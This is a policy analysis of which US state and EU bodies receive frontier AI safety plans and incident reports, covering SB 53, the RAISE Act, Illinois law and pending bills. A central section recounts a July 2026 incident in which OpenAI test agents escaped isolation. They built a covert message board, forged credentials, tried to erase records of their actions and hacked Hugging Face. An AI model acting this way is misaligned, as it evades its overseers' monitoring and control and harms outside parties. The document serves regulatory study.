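# Which government body should receive frontier AI safety plans and enforce the penalties

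## Safety plans and the public jobs they create

A frontier AI safety plan describes how a company that trains highly capable AI models will assess and limit the risk that one of them contributes to a catastrophe. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the most important developers to write such plans and report serious incidents. A public body has to receive these documents, and the same body or another has to act when a developer files nothing, files something false or breaks its own plan.

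California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to frontier developers, and New York and Illinois later copied its definitions almost word for word. In the statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety plan, but smaller ones must still report incidents.

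These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. European law is broader. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, the EU sets a lower computing threshold and adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

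SB 53 requires a plan to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model). Another topic is how the developer will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. That section is the incident response plan, which none of the three states requires as a separate document.

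In a hypothetical safety plan, a developer says it will test each new model for the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and sets a score above which it will treat the model as dangerous. If a model exceeds that score, the developer promises to add filters and tighten security before release. If those safeguards fail their own tests, it promises to withhold the model.

### From company policy to legal duty

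Companies first made promises of this sort voluntarily. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and define the risks it would consider intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. A signatory that ignored the commitments risked little beyond its reputation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international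 scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

California's legislature was already working on a bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, which would have required a safety plan before training began. The bill went through two quite different designs for the government's role. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes the June 2024 design. A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, would receive safety plans and incident reports, review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also advise the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, on possible violations, and the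 Attorney General would then go to court. The division would have been close to a specialised regulator, but without the power to impose penalties itself.

The Division had disappeared by the time the bill reached the governor. In the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, safety plans and incident reports would have gone straight to the Attorney General, who would also have enforced the law. The board had grown to nine members, with seats for specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but it would no longer have received safety plans. Its work had shrunk to approving or rejecting the regulations and guidance that an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, drafted on computing thresholds, audits and risk prevention. Whether SB 1047 is a precedent for a dedicated AI regulator therefore depends on the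 version.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The veto is weak evidence about which kind of public body California wanted, because Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mentioned the board only once, when describing the bill. He objected to the bill's scope, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences.

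Newsom also commissioned a study from three academics. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their systems and safety practices, and others can check it through whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. They thought existing regulators could deal with some of the risks uncovered by reports of harmful events, perhaps without new AI-specific powers, and that a review of those regulators' powers would show where the gaps lay. They took no position on any particular bill.

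Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law builds on the study's recommendations, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It creates no board or division. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it only partly addresses Newsom's complaint about regulating by size. However, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

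In passing SB 53, legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law requires a large developer to write a plan, publish it and comply with it, and makes breaking the plan a violation of state law. The company still decides what to promise in the plan, so the enforcing body holds each developer to a different text. A breach is easier to detect when the plan sets precise thresholds than when it is written in general terms.

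SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois soon followed. New York's governor had signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois enacted its own version on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

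### Five jobs for public bodies

Regulating safety plans involves at least five jobs, which require different skills and legal powers.

The receiving body mostly has to run a secure channel, store the documents safely, and track which have arrived and which are missing. Secrecy is the hard part, since an incident report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that an attacker could use.

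Reviewing a safety plan means reading and judging it. A reviewer can check whether the plan covers all ten topics, or can judge more deeply whether its safeguards would stop someone from misusing the model. Only the deeper review requires staff who understand how developers test models. A reviewer does not need the power to reject anything.

An investigator needs evidence beyond the documents a developer supplies, such as test results, internal messages and interviews with staff, and usually needs a legal power to demand it. Without that power, an official may be unable to see even the full safety plan. SB 53 lets a developer redact passages of its published plan for reasons such as trade secrecy or security, and requires it to keep the full text for five years, but gives no official an express right to see that text. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full plan on request.

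An agency can impose a penalty itself after a hearing, or a government lawyer can sue and let a court decide. Suing is slower and requires an office that can litigate against very rich companies.

Emergency action is a different kind of job from these. An emergency order tells a developer to contain an incident, or to restrict or suspend a model, and it may be needed even when nobody has broken a rule. The people who issue it must act fast and judge the technical facts under pressure, and a mistaken order does damage of its own. SB 1047 addressed this danger by requiring developers to take into account that shutting a model down could disrupt critical infrastructure.

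California's SB 53 splits these jobs between agencies. Suppose a large developer in California discovers that a model it uses internally has been hiding its actions from monitoring software, outside any test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 classes this as a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The office must review the report and may pass it to the Attorney General, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it cannot fine anyone under the act. If the developer's plan promised to suspend such a model and the developer kept it running, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. To get the model's logs, the Attorney General would have to rely on powers from other laws, because SB 53 adds none for this purpose.

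SB 53 does not give anyone the power to order the model switched off. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but what that authority can do next depends on other law. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the power to order a shutdown may exist under another law.

In California, the developer posts its safety plan on a website, and SB 53 does not require any agency to read it. The Attorney General can sue over a plan that fails to meet the statute's requirements, so someone in that office will presumably look. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The statute's text supports the description of trust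 better than that of verification, for which it relies on employees who report wrongdoing and outsiders who read what companies publish. The guide itself concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

New York and Illinois divide these jobs differently. New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office receives and reviews incident reports and can make rules, including one requiring developers to send it their safety plans. It can also fine large developers that don't file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Penalties for serious violations, such as making a false statement about risk or breaking a safety plan, require a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

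Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General both receive incident reports and must review them. From 2028, a private auditor whom the developer hires and pays will check each year whether the developer has met its duties on safety plans and disclosure. Illinois divides responsibility for penalties in a similar way to New York.

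None of the three acts assigns the emergency job to a public body. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 came closest, as it would have let the Attorney General ask a court for a full shutdown of a model after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required developers to build in the ability to shut their models down. CSIS reports that this "kill switch" was among the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one.

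This division of labour raises three questions. Who should do each of the five jobs, and should one body do several? How large must a penalty be for a company with billions of dollars in revenue to prefer complying to paying? And what happens to the regulators that can already claim authority over part of the field, whose mandates may extend to AI or conflict with the new laws?

In the three states, developers publish their safety plans and send incident reports and certain risk assessments to the receiving body. In the EU, the European Commission handles both receipt and enforcement through its AI Office. The AI Act's duties for developers took effect a year before the Commission's power to fine them.

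| Regime | Receiving body | Enforcing body | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the office itself for disclosure-statement failures | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Attorney General; the agency itself for disclosure-statement failures | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
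| European Union (AI Act) | European Commission (AI Office) | European Commission (AI Office) | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

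## Receiving plans and incident reports: filing, review and approval

A law can give the body that receives a safety plan one of three roles. A depositary stores the plan and records when it arrived. A reviewer must read the plan and respond to the developer, for instance by pointing out a missing threshold. An approver can reject the plan, and the developer cannot train or release the model until the approver accepts it.

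No state has a government body that approves frontier AI safety plans. California doesn't even have one that receives them, because a developer satisfies SB 53 by publishing its plan on its own website. In California, New York and Illinois, the receiving body must review the incident reports that developers send, but it doesn't have to reply, so a developer may never learn what the state concluded.

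### Depositary, reviewer or approver

A depositary is cheap, needs no technical experts, and holds a dated copy that the developer cannot alter. SB 53 lets a developer revise its plan at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days of a material change. An official who wants to know what the developer promised earlier may need the depositary's copy, because the old version may no longer be on the website. The drawback is that the public may assume someone has reviewed the plans, even though nobody is required to read them.

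Review can catch a mistake while the developer still has time to correct it, but the reviewer needs a standard to judge the plan against. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for plans. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A reviewer applying that law could object that a topic was missing, but would have no official basis for calling a safeguard too weak.

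Two pending bills would create a legal minimum for safety plans. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would set minimum standards for large developers' plans. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and would then review them annually. With a legal minimum, the government could act against a substandard plan without having to approve all the others.

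Only a body with the power to approve or reject plans can stop a bad one before the developer relies on it. This is a serious advantage when companies write their own promises. A body with power only to review plans could tell a developer that its test for biological weapons risk is too easy to pass, but the developer could use the test anyway.

The usual fear about approval is that it makes the state answerable for a bad plan. Suppose an agency approves that easy test, and a model that passed it later helps someone make a weapon. The developer will say in court and in public that it followed a plan the government had accepted, and the agency will have a motive to defend the plan when it should be investigating it. Officials who foresee this may protect themselves by demanding more paperwork or delaying every doubtful decision. A developer that needs to tighten a safeguard quickly would also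 have to wait for permission.

A legislature can address part of this problem by providing that approval is no defence. The New York and Illinois acts already preserve duties and remedies under other laws, and a similar clause could cover approved plans. Such a clause would not remove the political blame or the agency's reluctance to admit a mistake. A body that reviews plans without approving them would also face some blame after an accident if it had read a weak plan and said nothing.

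Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government, would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet this standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The government would be accountable for its licensing decisions. Verifiers would assess the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

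Even this lighter role may be too much for a new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the bill in its current form would produce "an unprepared, underpowered office". A depositary could still work despite such a start, but an office that had to approve plans could not, because every delay would hold up a model and every careless approval would carry the state's authority. For now, this lack of capacity and the lack of agreed standards are better reasons for caution about approval than the fear of blame.

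### What developers publish and what they send to the state

California makes plans public but keeps incident reports confidential. Besides its plan, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report that covers topics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

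Along with incident reports, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including unreleased ones. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators changed this in 2025 as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

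New York follows the same pattern, with somewhat firmer wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a plan to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas a Californian plan only has to describe how the developer "approaches" it. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. Every two years, large developers must renew the disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts.

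In Illinois the statement is due every year. Once audits begin in 2028, the developer must also publish the auditor's redacted report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also send the redacted report to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

None of the three states requires a developer to file an incident response plan, because the plan is only a section of the published safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would treat it the same way. A disaster agency would presumably want more detail than a public description gives, such as who can shut a model down at night and how long that takes. New York's office could require more without new legislation, because it can already make rules about plans for sharing information after an incident.

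SB 53 lets developers redact published documents on grounds that also include public safety and compliance with other laws, and New York and Illinois copy this permission. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information. The permission does not expressly cover incident reports or internal-use summaries sent to the state, although a developer can leave sensitive details out of a summary.

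Access to unredacted plans is limited. New York and California give no official an express right to see them. Illinois lets the private auditor see the unredacted plan, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes or copies. State officials who ask for the auditor's report get a redacted version. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, but gave the state no right to obtain one.

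The FRONTIER Act would also give private verifiers more access than officials. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, verifiers could see unredacted materials at any time, while the Under Secretary would receive redacted audit reports. The Under Secretary could, however, set standards for justifying redactions. A reviewer who sees only the public version of a plan can do little more than a well-informed journalist could, so access to the full text matters at least as much as a formal duty to review.

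### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any one of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
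- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The injury requirement leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft until somebody was hurt, however dangerous the model was. Legislators chose this limit deliberately. The California committee's analysis lists the restriction of certain incident types to those that result in harm as one of the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

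The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong commentary, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

California may also widen its definition. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1 to strengthen the law. The bill would extend reporting to the kind of loss-of-control incidents that occurred in the summer of 2026, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

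Another federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would cover near misses, in which harm to national security or public safety was averted only by something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as a third party's actions or luck. Reports would go to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, and the Secretary would set the deadline. Near misses are useful to a regulator because they reveal weak safeguards before anyone is hurt.

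California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. The legislature secured these terms late in the process. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Requiring a report on reasonable belief makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by continuing to investigate.

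| Law or bill | Does loss of control count without injury? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
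| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AB 1, California (pending) | Yes, for incidents like those of summer 2026 | 24 hours | State government, presumably the Office of Emergency Services |

New York and Illinois also copy California's separate requirement to report imminent danger to life within 24 hours, which AB 1 would shorten to one hour. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), interprets New York's 24-hour report as an addition to the 72-hour report. On that reading, a developer that has called the police must still file the 72-hour report with the office.

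### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is a good test of these definitions because it involved an obvious loss of control but no reported physical harm.

OpenAI (2026) gave its first account on July 21. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the agents' usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability. They were supposed to work in isolation, without direct internet access, but they got out to look for answers to the test.

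OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. It shows that the warning signs went back two months. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI blocked some of the agents' routes and resumed testing, but by July 8 the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.

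Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it shipped.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

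Of the five measures in the table, only SB 53 imposed a reporting duty at the time. Assuming the models were large enough to count as frontier models, three of its four triggers can be ruled out. Two of these, for stolen weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury, which none of the accounts mentions.

The trigger for a materialised catastrophic risk comes closer to applying, because the statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. On the most natural reading, however, such a risk materialises only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion, and the reported harm was far smaller.

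The remaining question is whether there was deception, and the answer is uncertain. OpenAI's timeline records that agents forged administrator credentials on the company's own systems, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI could reply that most of the agents' conduct was ordinary hacking, which bypasses a control without deceiving anyone.

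The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. It applies only to a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure how well models exploit software flaws. A defence lawyer would still point out that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and reduced their safeguards so that they would.

The statute also requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Yet the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is far from causing mass casualties. On the published facts, a state lawyer could credibly argue that SB 53 required a report, and OpenAI could credibly dispute it.

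If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had to file the report with the Office of Emergency Services by August 4, 15 days after July 20. That date is open to argument. OpenAI might say that it discovered a critical safety incident only when its investigators found the deception. The state might answer that an OpenAI team had seen forbidden activity in late May, although it is doubtful whether what the team saw then amounted to deception.

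New York and Illinois would have faced the same uncertainty, because they use the same definition. If their laws had been in force and the deception trigger had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by July 23, three days after it made the connection. The report would have gone to New York's new office and, in Illinois, to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General. OpenAI had already gone public by then, so a shorter deadline would have changed little, whereas the definition determines whether the state receives a report of such an event at all.

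The FRONTIER Act would have required a report of the escape, because loss of control is enough to trigger one under that bill. If the 72-hour deadline ran from July 20, the Under Secretary would have received the report by July 23, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's backers called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

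AB 1 is also meant to cover the incident, and its 24-hour deadline would have expired on July 21. The near-miss bill might have applied too, because Hugging Face, a third party, had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. But the government would have had to show that Hugging Face had prevented serious harm to national security or public safety.

A broader definition could produce more reports than a small office can handle. Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act defines loss of control. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act might have required a report in late May, when an agent first reached the internet against instructions, and another each time an agent in training sent a message through an unapproved channel. Some of those reports would have been valuable, since the May activity led to the July attack. A definition that covered unauthorised access to somebody else's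 systems, with or without injury, would have included the July attack but excluded most minor lapses in the laboratory.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's case for AB 1 starts from the same uncertainty. Her office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met SB 53's threshold, and that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. The statute's text supports this.

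Under SB 53, the state could have learned of the attack in two other ways, but neither is reliable. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the research model, it had to send a summary in its next periodic filing, which could have been up to three months away. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Hugging Face could presumably have done so. But Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and the Office of Emergency Services may review reports from the public but does not have to.

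### Candour and public scrutiny

The public cannot use state records to check whether OpenAI reported the attack. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports of wrongdoing from California's Public Records Act, so the state need not release them on request. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It must consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing an incident report to other parts of government.

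New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Illinois also protects auditors' working papers. New York's exemption for internal-use assessments cites section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, which a court would probably treat as a drafting error. More importantly, New York's exemption does not mention safety plans. If the office made a rule requiring developers to file unredacted plans, developers would have to rely on the general exceptions in the state's public-records law to keep those plans secret.

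Confidentiality is meant to encourage developers to report candidly. A developer that expects competitors, journalists and hackers to read its report will leave out the weakness that let the model escape, which is what an emergency agency most needs to know. Publishing an unrepaired flaw could also help attackers. These reasons for secrecy are strong in the first days after an incident but weaken once the developer has fixed the flaw.

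Even when a report is kept from the public, nothing in the three laws' reporting sections prevents the state from using it against the developer that filed it. In Illinois the Attorney General receives the report directly, and in New York the office that receives it must consider forwarding it to the Attorney General. A cautious company will therefore have its lawyers edit the report, no matter who else can read it.

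Lawyers reviewing an incident report under SB 53 will not have much to edit, because the law requires little detail. The reporting form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. OpenAI's public account of August 26 contains a dated timeline, an analysis of why the models misbehaved and a list of remedies. A one-paragraph confidential report could have satisfied California's law, so the state might have learned less from the required report than the public did from OpenAI's voluntary account.

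Voluntary publication depends on pressure, though, and OpenAI was under plenty of it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's first statement, industry leaders were pressing the company for more, and OpenAI would not say when its technical report would appear. OpenAI published it a month later, on the same day as an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that even then OpenAI had left some facts undisclosed. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, no outside victim would have raised the alarm.

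The receiving body could demand more information itself. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to disclose information relevant to an incident. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the office could also order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. New York's office can already make rules about information after an incident. Either approach would give officials a fuller account without giving it directly to competitors or attackers.

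The laws give the public only annual reports of anonymised, aggregated information. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If a report mentioned an attack on an outside company by escaped agents in July 2026, readers would easily identify the developer. An office that took the requirement seriously might publish little more than a count of incidents. The public would learn far more from a redacted version of each incident report, published after a delay. Illinois already requires developers to publish redacted audit reports within 30 days, but it has no such rule for incident reports.

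## Emergency office, financial regulator or attorney general: the choices made by US states

California, New York and Illinois gave nearly identical duties to different kinds of office. California's incident reports go to an emergency management agency, New York's go to a financial regulator, and Illinois's go to both an emergency management agency and the Attorney General. No state had an agency with long experience of frontier AI, so each legislature had to decide which other kind of experience mattered most.

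### What the job demands of an agency

An agency that receives incident reports needs staff with the technical skill to tell whether two sentences in a report describe a harmless malfunction or a model that has learned to evade its monitors. Few people can do this, and developers compete to hire them. Of the people who worked on the SB 53 implementation guide by Ziosi and colleagues, Michael Chen has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's 2025 study, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, went to OpenAI.

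An agency that may have to deal with an emergency, such as an escaped model, needs staff on duty at night, but safety plans are rarely urgent and can be reviewed during office hours. Experience with confidential filings helps with both tasks, because an agency that has handled trade secrets or police intelligence for years already has the secure systems and access rules that a new office would have to build.

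The agency also needs some power over companies, or developers will treat its questions as optional. It needs to be independent of the industry too, since officials who rely on developers for information, money or their next job may be lenient with them. Independence conflicts with the need for skilled staff, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to.

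Finally, using an existing agency would cost less. A state that expects a few dozen reports a year would waste money on a new round-the-clock office. But an agency that already has a large job may neglect a small new one, especially when both become urgent at the same time.

No existing agency does well on every count. These ratings are rough judgements of the agencies under the laws as enacted.

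| Criterion | California's emergency office | New York's office in the financial regulator | Illinois's emergency agency | An attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill in AI | A few specialists | Unproven | Unproven | Outside experts, case by case |
| Response at any hour | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Confidential filings | Good | Very good | Good | Good |
| Power over developers | Almost none | Rules; fines for disclosure failures | Fines for disclosure failures | Lawsuits |
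| Distance from industry | Good | Fair; developers pay a fee | Good | Good |
| Cost to taxpayers | Low | Low | Low | Low until it sues |

### How California chose its emergency office

In July 2025, SB 53 still gave the Attorney General nearly all of the government's duties under the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Attorney General would have received incident reports, used regulations to adjust which developers the law covered, and sued developers that broke it. The office already ran a whistleblower hotline. Under amendments the bill's author had accepted, it would also have received summaries of yearly independent audits from 2030.

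An advantage of this arrangement was that the lawyers who read about an escaped model could also sue the developer for breaking its plan. The committee doubted, however, that the Attorney General was "the appropriate authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat". It therefore made developers alert law enforcement first when a threat was imminent, and left the ordinary 15-day report with the Attorney General. The committee also worried that nobody else in government would see the reports, so it let the Attorney General share them with the governor, state departments and the legislature.

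By September the reports were going to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change in its analysis for a hearing on September 11 but gave no reason for it. The analysis repeats July's remark that the police can respond swiftly in ways the Attorney General may not, but replaces the Attorney General with the emergency office. The committee's staff were probably updating an old text in a hurry, since the amendments had appeared only days before, rather than claiming that a disaster agency responds no faster than a law office.

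There is little sign that the industry asked for the switch. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. The committee's list of changes made to satisfy opponents includes removing the audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope, but it does not include the new destination for incident reports.

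A more likely explanation is that the emergency office already worked on AI. On September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 896, which expanded the office's work on threats from generative AI. California Legislature's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires the office to analyse threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. According to the Governor of California (2024), the office was already working with frontier model companies on an analysis of energy infrastructure. Newsom may also have preferred the office because its director answers to the governor, whereas voters elect the Attorney General separately.

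If one office receives incident reports and another sues, the Attorney General may learn of an incident late or not at all. This separation probably does little to make developers more candid, because the emergency office can still forward their reports to the Attorney General.

### What the California office has built

California's emergency office, Cal OES, has set up a secure portal for incident reports and for large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The portal is on the web page of the office's cybersecurity unit, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The unit's staff know how intrusions work, so it is a sensible place to send a report like the one OpenAI might have filed about Hugging Face. They are less obviously suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

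Frontier AI is a very small part of the work of California's emergency office. According to a state Senate budget paper, the office coordinates disaster response, obtains federal help, administers grants for crime victims and oversees the state's threat assessment system. It also runs a warning centre day and night. The governor's budget for the office was $3 billion.

The office has begun to bring in specialists. Besides Chen, it has an adviser from a new residency programme run by the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state on science. In July, Friedrich (2026) announced in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* that the programme had placed its first two advisers at the emergency office and the Department of Technology. In August, the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme, which includes the emergency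 office, to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators detect and respond to cyberattacks.

The office's director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, was once a senior manager at Apple and had run the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety since 2021, according to Melhado (2026) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom names new director of Office of Emergency Services*. The energy safety office reviews electric utilities' wildfire prevention plans, so she has experience judging safety plans that companies write for themselves. However, the emergency office was already facing scrutiny over its overhaul of the state's 911 system when she took over, so it may not manage another difficult technical project well.

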